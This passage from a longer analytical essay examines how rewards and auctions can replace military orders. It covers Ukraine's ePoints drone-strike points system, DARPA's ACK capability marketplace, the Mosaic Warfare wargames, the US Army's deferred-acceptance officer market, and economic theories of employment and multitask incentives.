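A change in rewards could redirect a crew without an order. Suppose, using invented hit rates, that an hour of flying produces either 0.5 infantry casualties or 0.1 destroyed tanks, depending on which the crew looks for. If a tank is worth 40 points, an hour of hunting tanks earns 4 points on average.

| Points per infantryman | Points per hour hunting infantry | Points per hour hunting tanks | Better choice |
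|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 | Tanks |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | Tanks |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | Infantry |

A crew that cared only about points would switch entirely to infantry once the reward for infantry passed 8 points, so doubling the reward from 3 to 6 would have no effect, but doubling it again to 12 would. The ministry would struggle to predict the effect of a new reward unless it knew its crews' hit rates.

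The ministry can still get a useful result without knowing every crew's hit rate. A crew in a sector full of Russian infantry might hit 0.7 men an hour. It would switch to infantry at 6 points a man, because it would earn 4.2 points an hour instead of 4. A crew facing more armour would keep hunting tanks. The crews best placed to attack infantry would therefore switch first, which a distant headquarters might struggle to arrange by order. But the ministry no longer chooses where crews switch, and if every crew in one sector does so at once, nobody there will be looking for tanks.

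If the reward for a tank really fell to 8 points, the crew would earn only 0.8 points an hour from hunting tanks. It would then prefer to target infantry even at 3 points per soldier, and at 12 points it would earn more than seven times as much from infantry as from tanks.

A target that nobody can film earns nothing, whatever its official value, so proof matters as much as the reward. A burnt-out tank stays where it is, but other soldiers may carry a casualty away before the second drone arrives to film him. If the crew can film every tank but only 60 per cent of its infantry casualties, an hour of hunting infantry at 12 points per casualty earns an average of 3.6 points instead of 6, and the crew goes back to tanks.

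Orders, friends in the infantry and opinions about the war can also influence real crews. Five drone pilots whom Jacoby met in Sloviansk said that points had no effect on what they attacked, and that they tried to kill as many Russians as they could. Their unit got most of its drones from charities, so it had less to gain from points than most. But Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot who analyses combat lessons for a drone regiment, said in Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026) that the system was "absolutely" encouraging soldiers to go after different types of target.

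### What units say has gone wrong

The most dangerous distortion came early in the programme, when an infantryman was worth 3 points. Shevko reports that, as expected from the worked example, some drone teams chased armoured vehicles and ignored infantry who were getting dangerously close to Ukrainian positions. The reward for infantry rose to 6 points after a heated debate at one of the monthly briefings that Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, led with the top drone commanders.

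That increase and the later one drew complaints from the other side of the debate. Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer and drone pilot, said that the country was now rewarding the death of "cannon fodder" and that crews no longer had a reason to look for the air-defence systems that shot down Ukraine's most expensive aircraft. An intelligence officer told Jacoby that the focus on soldiers took pressure off the Russian guns and rockets covering their advance. Prickly conceded that his unit now concentrated more on killing soldiers but said it still destroyed tanks.

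The neglect of air defences doesn't seem to have lasted. Ukrainian drones hit 128 air-defence systems and radars in December 2025, the most in any month up to then, according to UNN's *Українські військові у грудні ліквідували понад 33 тисячі росіян дронами*. The increase may have come from orders, a change in the points or better drones.

Crews that fly deep behind Russian lines have a different complaint. A soldier from the 411th drone regiment told Shevko that his unit flew 10 or 15 kilometres into the enemy's rear, where it often couldn't confirm what it had hit, and that those missions earned no points. In January 2026 the ministry said it planned to award more points for distant hits, to cut off Russian supplies (hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026)). That will help crews that can bring back a second video, but unconfirmed hits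 will still earn nothing.

Competition also leads some units to withhold intelligence from their neighbours and others to move drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, leaving positions exposed, according to Shevko. A soldier called Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Dev.ua collected soldiers' replies to a post by Fedorov, and one soldier wrote that the system made rivals of units that ought to act together.

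Two of these practices follow from how the programme awards points. A crew that tells its neighbour about a hidden gun loses the points if the neighbour hits it first. Drones waiting in a quiet sector earn little because it contains few targets. Their presence may be keeping the sector quiet, but crews can't earn points for deterring an attack because there is nothing to film.

Shevko's sources also worried that strong units would gain a permanent lead. Denys N., a pilot in the 152nd brigade, compared the system to football's Premier League, where a club that starts without resources never catches up. Such a lead seems likely if strong units also earn more for each drone they fly. Suppose the state gives one unit 200 drones a month and another 100, and each drone they fly earns a fifth of a new one. After several months, they will be flying about 250 and 125 a month. The gap has grown, but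 the stronger unit still has twice as many drones as the weaker one, as it did before the bonus. Now suppose the stronger unit also has enough reconnaissance drones to film nearly every hit, so that each drone it flies earns two-fifths of a new one. It will end up flying about 333 a month, nearly three times as many as the other unit. (These numbers are invented, except the fifth, which matches the 20 per cent that Shevko reported for many units.) Giving weak units more reconnaissance drones might therefore do more for fairness than changing the points.

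The same ten units fill the ranking partly because of their equipment and partly because they are better than others, and the programme exists to give better units more. Kabachynskyi found that half of the top ten at the start of 2025 were little-known units that had not been able to raise money through fame, so for them the points were fairer than donations.

Late deliveries caused much of the early anger. Captain Oksana Rubanyak, who commanded a company of attack drones, told Shevko in June 2025 that her unit had been waiting since January for the drones it had earned. Fedorov had already admitted that supply could not keep up with the number of kills. If the ministry's average delivery time of 10 days is accurate, the relaunch has largely solved this problem.

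Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who leads the Achilles drone regiment, one of the highest-ranked units, blamed a minority of selfish commanders rather than the programme. He said these commanders cared more about prestige than coordination, but that most units chose to cooperate. His regiment and a National Guard brigade had recently destroyed three vehicles together. Both could have claimed one of the vehicles, but each commander insisted that the other take the credit for it.

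Fedorenko is right that no rule makes a commander hide intelligence. But his example also shows that a generous commander had to give up points to behave well, and a unit short of drones might not be able to spare the points. Replacing a selfish commander would help only if the next one was willing to give up points. Fedorenko's explanation also fits badly with the neglect of infantry. The General Staff responded to that neglect by raising the reward, which suggests that it saw the points as part of the cause. Fedorenko also leads a regiment near the top of the table, so he has seen less of the system's disadvantages than the commander of a new unit has.

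### Did the points raise Russian losses?

In April 2025, Fedorov said that raising the reward for enemy infantry from two points to six had doubled the number of enemies destroyed in a month, according to a *Politico* report cited by Euromaidan Press. A year later, he said that the next increase had also "paid off."

The official figures show large rises in Russian casualties. Digital State UA reports that drones killed or wounded more than 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. The figure reached 33,019 in December. But October 2024 was only the third month of a pilot, and the count excludes casualties caused by units outside the programme, so part of the rise may come from more units joining and sending in videos. The participation figures don't settle how large this effect was. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes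 ‘viral’* (2025) says that 400 units were taking part, up from 95 in August, while other reports had counted more than 400 before August. The figure of 95 may cover only units that had joined the relaunched version.

Russian losses also had other causes. The Washington Post points to Russia's practice of sending masses of troops to attack Ukrainian positions, and notes that losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in. Ukrainian units also had more drones. They ordered 4 billion hryvnias' worth through the programme in the first two and a half months after its relaunch, and the total passed 20 billion by March 2026. ePoints helped units get those drones, but the extra drones could have raised Russian losses even if the reward for infantry had not changed. To show that the higher reward made the difference, the ministry would have to separate its effect from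 that of the extra drones.

The change in Russian tactics makes this harder still. Russia pulled its vehicles back from the front and sent forward small groups of infantry, and Hrytseniuk said this was why Ukraine raised the reward for killing soldiers. Ukrainian crews would have met more infantry and fewer tanks even if the points had stayed the same. The new tactics could have caused both the higher reward and the higher losses.

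The government says the reward doubled in September 2025. The 7th Air Assault Corps (2025), which was defending the area around Pokrovsk, counted 1,456 Russian soldiers killed or wounded in August and 1,851 in September, a rise of 27 per cent. If drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties, as Ukrainian commanders estimate, and the new reward had doubled the number they caused, the total should have risen by about 70 per cent. The figures are some evidence against a sudden doubling, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. They cover one month's change in one sector, and the corps did not mention points. If the reward had already gone up in June, there would also be no reason to expect a jump in September.

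The total number of targets hit also rose by 31 per cent between November and December 2025, without any reported change in the reward for infantry. A delayed response to the September change, as crews learned new habits, could explain some of the rise, but so could the season or the supply of drones.

It is more plausible that the points changed which targets units attacked. Both Zhluktenko and Prickly describe such a shift, and it doesn't require soldiers to fight harder. A good test would compare what the same crews attacked before and after a change of reward, including crews that got few of their drones through the programme. The new reward for jet-powered drones makes such a test possible. If the points work, ground crews should start shooting down more jet drones relative to propeller-driven ones, after allowing for how many of each Russia sends. Faster interceptors arriving at the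 same time would still make the result hard to interpret, so the ministry would learn more if it introduced the next reward in some sectors a month before the others.

Even a proven rise in Russian casualties would not show that the programme was helping Ukraine to win. In January 2026, Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of 50,000 Russian losses a month, enough to exceed the number of replacements. In the same speech, *Ukraine Must Maintain Leadership and Prevail in Every Cycle of Technological Development* (2026), he told drone units that enemy losses could not be their only objective and that they also had to disrupt supplies, control the area behind the front and protect Ukraine from attack drones. The analyst Michael Kofman told the Washington Post that killing infantry would not be enough. Casualties are a proxy measure, a countable substitute for a goal that is hard to count, and the ministry's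 later rewards for operators, reconnaissance and air defence suggest that officials know this.

### What commanders lost and gained

People still set the priorities under ePoints. The General Staff pressed for the higher infantry reward, and Fedorov told the BBC that the data could suggest changes but military strategy was always the foundation. But generals now share this work with civilians. The Ministry of Digital Transformation made the programme's rules until at least the relaunch. The government writes the main rules into a Cabinet of Ministers resolution, which it had to amend to raise the reward for jet-powered drones. Jacoby's article describes the adjustable points as a new tool of command and control for Kyiv, which is fair as long as a person decides when to adjust them.

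Senior commanders lost some control over who gets equipment. Under central supply, a staff can send drones to a quiet sector before an expected attack, whereas under ePoints the drones go to the unit that earned them the previous month. A software developer quoted by Shevko objected that weapons should follow "sound military planning, not leaderboards". Commanders can still fill gaps by moving crews or using centrally supplied drones, but this would be much harder if ePoints became the main source of drones rather than a supplement.

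Commanders of drone units can now choose their equipment, which they could rarely do before. Kyiv used to send whatever it had, often basic models that soldiers had to rebuild for the conditions at the front. Prickly said that his unit now deals directly with manufacturers and orders exactly what it needs. Units can also buy cameras, repeaters and other components, so a workshop near the front can adapt a drone to a new kind of jamming without waiting for a new model. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this gives real authority over equipment to people who know what works. The procurement agency keeps some control, because units can spend points only on products from manufacturers it has approved.

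Commanders can still override the points system. Prickly said that his unit chose its targets in real time, with commanders following up leads from pilots, and that it did whatever it needed to win. If he orders a crew to leave a tank and help the infantry, the points table gives the crew no right to refuse. But a tank earns 40 points and a Vampire heavy drone requires 43, so he might be giving up most of a drone to protect a trench. An officer may still make that choice every time, but it will be harder for one whose unit is short of drones and whose superiors watch the ranking.

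The power to override the points is especially important because they change slowly. Officials corrected the reward for infantry only after drone commanders debated it, but an infantry assault can be over in minutes. Before the correction, only an officer on the spot could have told a crew to stop chasing vehicles. Rewards have therefore replaced some orders that set general priorities and distribute supplies, but Ukraine still depends on commanders for decisions that can't wait for the points to be revised.

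The chain of command also still answers for each strike. A crew that attacks the wrong target can't defend itself by showing how many points the target was worth. It is less clear who is responsible for the points table, because several bodies had a part in the programme. When crews ignored advancing infantry because a soldier was worth 3 points, whoever chose that number was partly responsible. Fedorenko blamed the commanders at the front, who had not set the reward.

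## Auctions and matching systems that allocate forces without orders

Ukraine's points affect which targets crews prefer, but they don't divide the work between crews. If every crew in a sector goes after tanks, a commander still has to send one to do something else. Since the 1990s, American defence researchers have looked for ways for forces to divide tasks among themselves, first by sharing information and later by bidding through software.

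### Replacing "command and control"

In *Power to the Edge* (2003), David Alberts and Richard Hayes argued that military hierarchies suited a time when information was scarce and moved slowly. Once a network lets everyone see the same picture, they wrote, the people in contact with the enemy should have the right to decide. Units could then coordinate without waiting for instructions. They called this self-synchronisation and said it required competence at every level, trust, good shared information and a clear understanding of the commander's intent.

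In 2007 Alberts proposed replacing the term "command and control" with "focus and convergence". Focus is the shared purpose of an operation, and convergence is the process of bringing everyone's actions into line with it. Neither word implies that anyone is in charge. According to a conference report published by the software company SAP (2007), Alberts accepted that traditional methods could sometimes achieve adequate focus and convergence, but he saw an urgent need for new ones.

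His proposal makes most sense for operations such as disaster relief, where armies, ministries and charities work side by side and have to negotiate a purpose because none of them can give orders to the rest. It is less convincing for a single army at war. Two drone crews might both see a bridge that enemy reinforcements will cross tonight, agree on every fact, and still disagree about whether to destroy it, because their own side might need it for an attack next week. Someone has to decide whether stopping the reinforcements matters more than keeping the bridge. Alberts and Hayes already assumed this when they described self-synchronisation, since one of their conditions was a commander's intent.

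Alberts later described command in much the same way. In *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, Kott and Alberts (2017) considered forces in which robots and software agents outnumber people. They defined command as establishing intent (goals, priorities, rules and constraints) and then assigning roles and responsibilities. They expected machines to be better than people at control, because machines can adjust a plan quickly and without attachment to past decisions.

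Kott and Alberts also identified a problem with giving machines an intent. People tend to be vague about what they want and leave many assumptions unspoken. Machines need formal goals and exact priorities, which the two thought people would find "difficult and infuriating" to provide. A human crew might guess that the army needs the bridge next week, but a machine needs that information in a form it can use, such as a number.

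### How a task auction works

In a task auction, someone announces a list of tasks and gives each one a value. Units or machines reply with bids stating the fuel, ammunition, risk and lost time each task would involve. Software then chooses the assignment with the highest total value after subtracting the winning bids.

Suppose a unit can attack one target tonight. Destroying a bridge is worth 10 points but would use up 4, for a net gain of 6. Destroying a supply convoy is worth 8 and would use up only 1, for a net gain of 7, so the unit chooses the convoy. If headquarters raises the value of the bridge to 12, the bridge's net gain rises to 8 and the unit switches to the bridge without being ordered to.

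Now add a second unit and put the value of the bridge back to 10.

| | Bridge (worth 10) | Convoy (worth 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A's cost | 4 | 1 |
| Unit A's net gain | 6 | 7 |
| Unit B's cost | 9 | 3 |
| Unit B's net gain | 1 | 5 |

If each unit chose for itself, both would attack the convoy and the bridge would survive. The auction software sends A to the bridge and B to the convoy because that gains 11 in total, while the reverse gains 8. This coordination is an advantage over a plain table of rewards, but it gives A a task it wouldn't have chosen. If A has to accept, the software's message is hard to distinguish from an order.

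As with the radar bonus, whoever sets the values is in effect commanding. An officer who raises the bridge's value from 10 to 12 points changes what A does as surely as an order would. The officer also decides how many points to deduct for the likely loss of a drone or a soldier.

Engineers have practical reasons to prefer bidding to a central plan. Airy et al. (2009), in *Market Based Adaptive Resource Allocation for Distributed Rescue Teams*, note that a central computer can find very good solutions, but that collecting all the necessary information can overload communications, and that the method often doesn't scale. In an auction, each team works out its own costs and sends only its bids. A common scale of value also lets the system compare different kinds of resources, such as a helicopter and a ground vehicle.

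That common scale is also the method's main weakness. The example adds the value of the bridge to the value of the convoy, but if the bridge falls before the convoy reaches it, the convoy may be stuck on the wrong side and hardly worth attacking. Headquarters would then need a value for the pair as well as for each target. Twenty possible targets have just over a million (2²⁰) combinations, and although a planner can ignore most of them, he or she has to know which ones matter.

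Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, doubt that numbers can capture this kind of judgement. Commanders understand a war through mental models that include its context and political consequences, and Simpson and colleagues think it may be infeasible to turn these models into metrics for AI. They also warn of a "fragility trap", in which a system built for speed fails to recognise an unexpected event but keeps recommending actions rapidly. For example, if a ceasefire begins while the bridge is still worth 12, the auction will keep soliciting bids to destroy it.

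### DARPA's marketplace

DARPA has tried to build something close to a task auction in its Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs programme, or ACK. A kill chain is the sequence of sensor, decision and weapon that leads to a strike, and a kill web offers many possible sequences across the services. In C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020), Tim Grayson, who ran the DARPA office responsible, said the programme used e-commerce tools and online auction technology. An available aircraft "raises its hand" when the Army needs help. Grayson described the attitude to the supplier's methods as "How you get there, how you're going to do it, don't care."

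DARPA's programme page, *ACK*, divides the participants into consumers, who need something done, and suppliers, who can do it. Software that DARPA calls a "Virtual Liaison" represents them in a "Capability Marketplace". But according to the page, researchers were still investigating the "bid and offer language", and it doesn't specify what currency, if any, a bid uses. DARPA also acknowledges that because each service has its own missions and authorities, it is hard to put a price on the Navy lending a ship to somebody else's mission.

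DARPA tested ACK during an Air Force demonstration in the late summer of 2020, when an air commander had to defend against incoming cruise missiles. According to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), the software analysed thousands of options and recommended which assets to use. The commander selected a plan, and the software sent it to other systems, which used automated messages to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles. The marketplace therefore did the staff's work of finding available forces and passing on instructions, but the commander still gave the order.

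That person may not have understood the alternatives well, since nobody can compare thousands of options during a missile attack. Lisa Sanders, then director of science and technology at Special Operations Command, saw this as an advantage, telling the conference where Grayson spoke that such tools would let operators make "a decision that their brain wouldn't have come up with on its own". Much of the real authority over such a decision would lie with the software and the people who built it.

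BAE Systems received a software contract worth about $3.1 million in December 2019. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work* reports a second contract, worth $6.5 million, in August 2021 for software that tracks the state of each task and updates the plan during a live exercise. That contract is the latest dated public step in the programme. DARPA's programme page was still online in April 2026 and used the present tense, but that is weak evidence that work continues, and the page mentions no use by ordinary units.

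### Human command and machine control

The most detailed proposal for commanding through an auction is *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. *Mosaic Warfare* develops a DARPA concept for breaking up expensive ships, aircraft and troop formations into many smaller, cheaper elements that a commander could quickly recombine. DARPA paid for the study, and Patt had been deputy director of the office behind the concept, so it isn't an independent assessment.

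Clark and colleagues argue that no human staff could manage so many elements, and they divide the work into "human command" and "machine control". The commander decides on an approach, writes the task orders and chooses which units are available. The software requests bids and builds several courses of action from them, and the commander selects one. A bid is closer to a job application than a price, since its quality depends on factors such as the unit's distance, condition and likelihood of success.

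Software would also help decide who commands whom. Clark and colleagues expect an enemy to jam long-range communications, so they want commanders to control whichever forces they can still reach. When a large force loses contact with its headquarters, the software would divide it into cells and place each one under a local commander. A captain might direct drones that were under someone else's command an hour earlier. She would have more authority than before, within limits set by a program.

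The study compared this system with traditional planning in three wargames set around 2035. Mosaic and traditional teams had forces of roughly equal capability and faced the same opponents. In the third and hardest game, both teams had to weaken a network of sensors and missiles in East Africa. The Mosaic team achieved its objectives after two of the three phases, while the traditional team still hadn't by the end. The Mosaic team lost more units, but they were mostly small or unmanned and cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's losses.

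We can learn little about the auction from these results, because the Mosaic team had different forces as well as different software, and either could explain its success. The team also had more players, divided into three planning cells, and Clark and colleagues accept that this may have let it plan more actions at once. The enemy followed a script, so the games couldn't test whether a thinking opponent would have been confused. The designers also assumed that engineers had already solved the problems of supply, communications, autonomy and AI control.

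One result suggests that ordinary delegation could bring some of the same benefits without an auction. The Mosaic team's lead in the number of simultaneous actions narrowed in the third game, largely because returning players on the traditional team had begun to practice mission command, leaving more decisions to subordinate units. But as losses mounted, the traditional team went back to planning tactics in detail and took so long over its fifth turn that it had no time for a sixth.

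The games are more informative about how people behave when software offers them a finished plan. Players quickly accepted the system and most of its proposals, which they regarded as "85 percent solutions". Each proposal came with a single number combining its estimated effectiveness with how well it met the commander's criteria. Clark and colleagues say that this number wasn't a true measure of the force's capability, but players used it to choose among the three options. The designers had simplified the software so much that it couldn't explain in detail how its plans would work, but players still tended to accept them without much question.

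The rules also barred a Mosaic commander who disliked all three options from writing his own plan. He had to change the task orders and run the software again. Clark and colleagues defend this rule because it stopped commanders from falling back on predictable tactics. But it also stopped them from designing courses of action, which van Creveld treats as part of what a command system does. The designers could have preserved that power by letting the commander write a fourth option, though this would have made the process somewhat slower.

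Clark and colleagues say that a system that decided which tasks need doing, wrote its own task orders and approved the resulting plan would require general AI, which their concept doesn't use. However, they expect commanders to scrutinise recommendations less as the software builds up a good record, and they suggest that it could later send orders to units directly. A commander would then still write the task orders but might know little about what followed from them.

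### The comparison with ride-hailing

The Pentagon has compared its wider plan for linking the services to Uber. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022) reports that, just as Uber links riders and drivers through separate apps, joint command would connect sensors from every service to the forces able to respond. Clark and colleagues also compare their bidding system to ride-hailing.

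The Uber analogy works for finding the nearest suitable weapon, but less well when two commanders need the same aircraft. Uber can raise the fare until one passenger decides to wait, and the other loses nothing. If one brigade gets the aircraft, soldiers in the other may die, and their commander will want to know who decided that his need was smaller. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* notes that some people question how much the system will need humans to make decisions in real time, and whether it is appropriate to reduce their role in military decisions.

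Allies complicate matching because each country has its own rules of engagement. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, a research question posed by Air Force planners, asks how a mosaic force could respect each country's rules. A Danish drone might be the best match for a target that Denmark's government wouldn't allow it to attack. The Danish bid would have to include that restriction, and a Danish officer would need to be able to update it during the battle.

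The Air Force planners' question, which was online in July 2026, describes the joint force as moving towards a mosaic concept, so the idea still has supporters. But Maven is the software that American forces have adopted most widely. In public descriptions of Maven and of the tools in the Air Force's DASH trials, software proposes matches to a person rather than having units bid against each other. Using auctions to allocate combat forces is still a proposal, though there have been some demonstrations.

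### Bidders with a reason to lie

The auction in the example works only if the units report their costs honestly. Suppose Unit A doesn't want to attack the bridge and claims it would cost 9 instead of 4. The software calculates that sending A to the bridge and B to the convoy would gain 6, while the reverse would gain 8, so it sends B to the bridge. A gets the easy job, B attacks the bridge at a cost of 9, and the true total gain falls from 11 to 8.

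*Resource Allocation in Dynamic Environments* describes how soldiers who overstate their need for a shared resource, such as a sensor, may help their own unit while making the whole mission less likely to succeed. It proposes a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a method from auction theory that makes truthful reporting each participant's best strategy. An earlier report by the Software Engineering Institute (2008) tested whether such mechanisms could improve a combat group's shared picture of the battle when the network had too little bandwidth for everyone's radar data.

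The method leaves each unit with a net gain equal to the amount it adds to the total. Without Unit A, the best outcome is for B to attack the convoy, which gains 5. If A tells the truth, the total is 11, so A has added 6. The system pays A 10 credits for attacking the bridge, which leaves 6 after its cost of 4. If A lies, the true total is only 8, so A has added 3. The system pays it 4 credits for attacking the convoy, which leaves 3 after its cost of 1. A does better by telling the truth, even though it gets the harder job.

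This works only if the credits are worth having. A unit could spend them on equipment, as Ukrainian units do with ePoints, or on priority in later auctions. But a unit that had spent its credits could then be outbid for an aircraft when it is about to be overrun. A headquarters would need the power to give the unit more credits or override the auction, and using that power would be ordinary command.

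Using machines may solve only part of the problem. A drone has no wish to stay out of danger and can calculate its bid from its fuel, position and weapons. Kott and Alberts expect machines to have no personal agendas and to negotiate better with each other than with people. But the organisations that own the machines do have agendas. An air force that wanted to keep its aircraft for its own missions could program them to quote a high cost for helping the army. A commander could not check that bid in the marketplace that DARPA designed, because suppliers can offer an effect without revealing how they would achieve it. DARPA intends this to protect secret capabilities.

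A machine's bid can also be wrong by accident. Kott and Alberts point out that a cyber-attack may compromise what a machine perceives. Even without an attack, auctions tend to favour bidders who underestimate the cost, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose attacking the bridge would cost any of five drones 6 points, but their estimates are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The task goes to the drone with the estimate of 4, which may be low because its sensors missed an air-defence battery. The same can happen with human crews, so an auction may assign the most dangerous jobs to the bidders who most underestimate the danger.

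A human crew's bid can reflect information that a machine's bid does not. A crew may bid to avoid a mission because of the danger, but also because it is exhausted or has noticed something odd about the target. A commander can't tell which from the bid alone, whereas an officer who gives an order in person can ask why the crew objects.

### The US Army's market for officers

The best evidence on how soldiers behave in a military market comes from personnel management. US Army officers change posts every few years. Assignment officers at a central command used to match them to vacancies largely by hand, but in 2019 the Army introduced a market for most of the officers due to move. Officers rank the vacancies, units rank the officers, often after interviewing them, and a deferred acceptance algorithm matches them.

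Suppose that Ann and Ben both want a post in Germany most, while Carl prefers Kansas. The algorithm first proposes each officer to his or her favourite unit. The unit in Germany prefers Ben to Ann, so it provisionally keeps him and rejects her. Ann's second choice is the unit in Kansas, which prefers her to Carl and drops him. Carl's second choice is the unit in Germany, which prefers him to Ben, so Ben loses his place and goes to his second choice, Alaska. Everyone now has a post. Ben would still prefer Germany, but the unit there would rather have Carl.

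In this version of the algorithm, an officer can't get a better post by lying about her preferences, provided that the units' rankings stay the same. Units can sometimes gain by lying, and they can also talk to officers beforehand. A battalion might promise to rank an officer first if she ranks it first. She may then put it above the post she wants most because the promise feels safer.

Jonathan Davis, Kyle Greenberg and Damon Jones studied the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (2023). The Army matches more than 14,000 officers a year through over 100 separate markets for different ranks and specialities. The researchers randomly chose which markets would use the algorithm, and assignment officers continued to make the matches in the rest. In the markets with the algorithm, about a sixth fewer officers left the Army in their first year in the new post, but the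 difference disappeared in the second year. The algorithm had no detectable effect on performance evaluations or promotions. Officers in these markets were 10 per cent more likely to report their true preferences, but many still misreported them, and the researchers suspect that private understandings between officers and units were part of the reason.

The market took the choice of individual matches away from the central assignment officers and gave much of it to the officers being matched and the commanders of the units they would join. In this case, an algorithm gave some commanders more authority over who served under them. Army headquarters still decided how many vacancies each unit could fill and could make exceptions, for instance to keep married couples together. After the matching, it issued ordinary orders, and an officer who disliked the result had to obey them or try to leave.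 The Army was still holding rounds of the market in 2024, but the market's status in 2026 is uncertain.

In a related scheme that began in 2006, West Point cadets could bid three extra years of service to improve their chances of joining a popular branch, such as aviation. Economists found that the rules could make a cadet serve the extra years for a place he would have got anyway. He might therefore have done better to hide his willingness to serve longer, which was what the Army wanted to know. The Army worked with Greenberg and the economists Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez on new rules, which it introduced for the class of 2021.

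The Army could find these faults gradually because a bad match leaves an officer disappointed and a personnel office has months to correct it. An auction for strikes would need usable bids within minutes from crews who could die carrying out the strikes they won.

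## Why rewards misfire in war, and when they have worked

Crews in combat have little time to bargain over what they will do next. Economists have used the difficulty of such bargaining to explain why organisations give orders. A company could buy each task separately, as a householder buys a repair from a plumber, but most companies pay people a wage and tell them what to do as the need arises.

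### Why organisations use orders

Herbert Simon compared sales contracts with employment contracts in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). A sales contract names the task in advance, while under an employment contract the worker accepts whatever task the employer chooses, within agreed limits. The employment contract works better when nobody yet knows which task will be useful.

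Suppose a drone crew can spend tomorrow either hunting radars or flying ammunition to the infantry. There is a 60 per cent chance that enemy air defences will be the main problem, in which case hunting radars will be worth 10 and ammunition flights nothing. Otherwise the infantry will be cut off, and ammunition flights will be worth 8 and hunting radars nothing. If the force fixes the task tonight, it gets an average of 6 from radars or 3.2 from ammunition, compared with 9.2 if a commander waits until morning to see which problem it faces before giving the order.

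The disadvantage of this flexibility falls on the crew, because the commander may choose the task they would most like to refuse. *Use and Abuse of Authority*, by Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt, reports an experiment on Simon's trade-off. People in the employer's role strongly preferred the employment contract, but selfish ones exploited workers they would not meet again, and the workers resisted. Because of this risk, Simon had also worked out what limits an employment contract should place on the employer. Military command has a limit of this kind, since soldiers are required to obey only lawful orders.

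A ministry could match the commander's 9.2 with a conditional price list, offering 10 for radars in one situation and 8 for ammunition flights in the other. But such a list soon becomes too long to write. MacLeod (2000), in *Complexity and Contract*, considers a worker with ten tasks, each with two possible levels of cost and two of benefit. That makes about a million situations (4¹⁰), and if agreeing on each one costs a cent, the contract costs about $10,000. With three levels of cost and three of benefit, it costs $35 million, and if the number of tasks also rises to 15, it costs $2 trillion. MacLeod concludes that even sophisticated technology would not make it possible to write a contract covering every situation.

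Real points tables avoid the problem by giving each task a fixed number of points, which will be wrong whenever the situation is unusual. Software could do better by changing the points as conditions change, because it would have to value tasks only for the situation that had arisen. MacLeod's analysis partly supports this, finding that sales contracts do as well as orders if both sides can agree on new terms after they see the situation and before anyone acts. But a person or formula still has to determine by morning that ammunition is now worth more than radars, which is the same judgement a commander needs to make to give the order.

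Raith (2021), in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, thinks Simon picked out the wrong feature of employment. Raith argues that what matters, even if there is only one task, is that an employee has agreed to work, while a contractor can decline the job or demand more money. His argument applies well to war because military operations often need everyone at once. If an attack depends on five units and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a bonus to take part, all five will turn up only 59 per cent of the time. Raith finds that employment becomes more attractive when workers depend on each other in this way.

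Neither theory fits conscripts, because they never agreed to serve. *Hierarchy and Protestant Ethic*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, reinterprets Simon's model as a study of social domination, which may fit conscripts better.

Orders can also arrive too late. MacLeod's example is a firefighter in a burning building, who can't renegotiate a contract in the middle of the blaze and often can't wait for instructions either. A drone crew whose radio is jammed is in the same position. MacLeod's solution is for a superior to judge the worker's performance afterwards and pay a bonus if it was good. This works as long as the two of them tend to agree on what good performance is, so that the worker can expect a fair verdict. Armies already do something similar with medals and promotion, and mission command tries to create the shared understanding that such judgements need. (The comparison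 with mission command is an inference.)

### What a reward leaves out

Rewards can misfire even when everyone has foreseen the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that a strong reward for work an employer can measure draws effort away from work the employer can't. Their example was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but critics feared they would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and spoken communication in order to drill the skills in the test.

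A military unit faces the same choice. Suppose a drone unit has 10 hours to divide between hitting targets and sharing intelligence with its neighbours. Each hour of hitting targets is worth 2 to the force, and each of the first four hours of sharing is worth 3. After four hours of sharing, the unit has nothing useful left to share.

| Arrangement | Hours hitting targets | Hours sharing | Value to the force |
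|---|---|---|---|
| Best split of 10 hours | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Bonus for hits only | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| No bonus, unit works 9 hours | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| No bonus, unit works 7 hours | 3 | 4 | 18 |

A unit that cares only about the bonus stops sharing, and the force loses 4. In the last two rows, the ministry drops the bonus, and the unit works a little less but still shares what it knows. The force is better off without the bonus as long as the unit would work more than 8 hours anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved more generally that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. They thought this might explain why companies use bonuses much less than simpler theories predict.

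Their result depends on people being willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage. If the unit would do almost nothing without a bonus, 20 is a good result. Armies usually have orders, training and a sense of duty to keep people working, so the case for a bonus is weaker than in a firm with idle staff.

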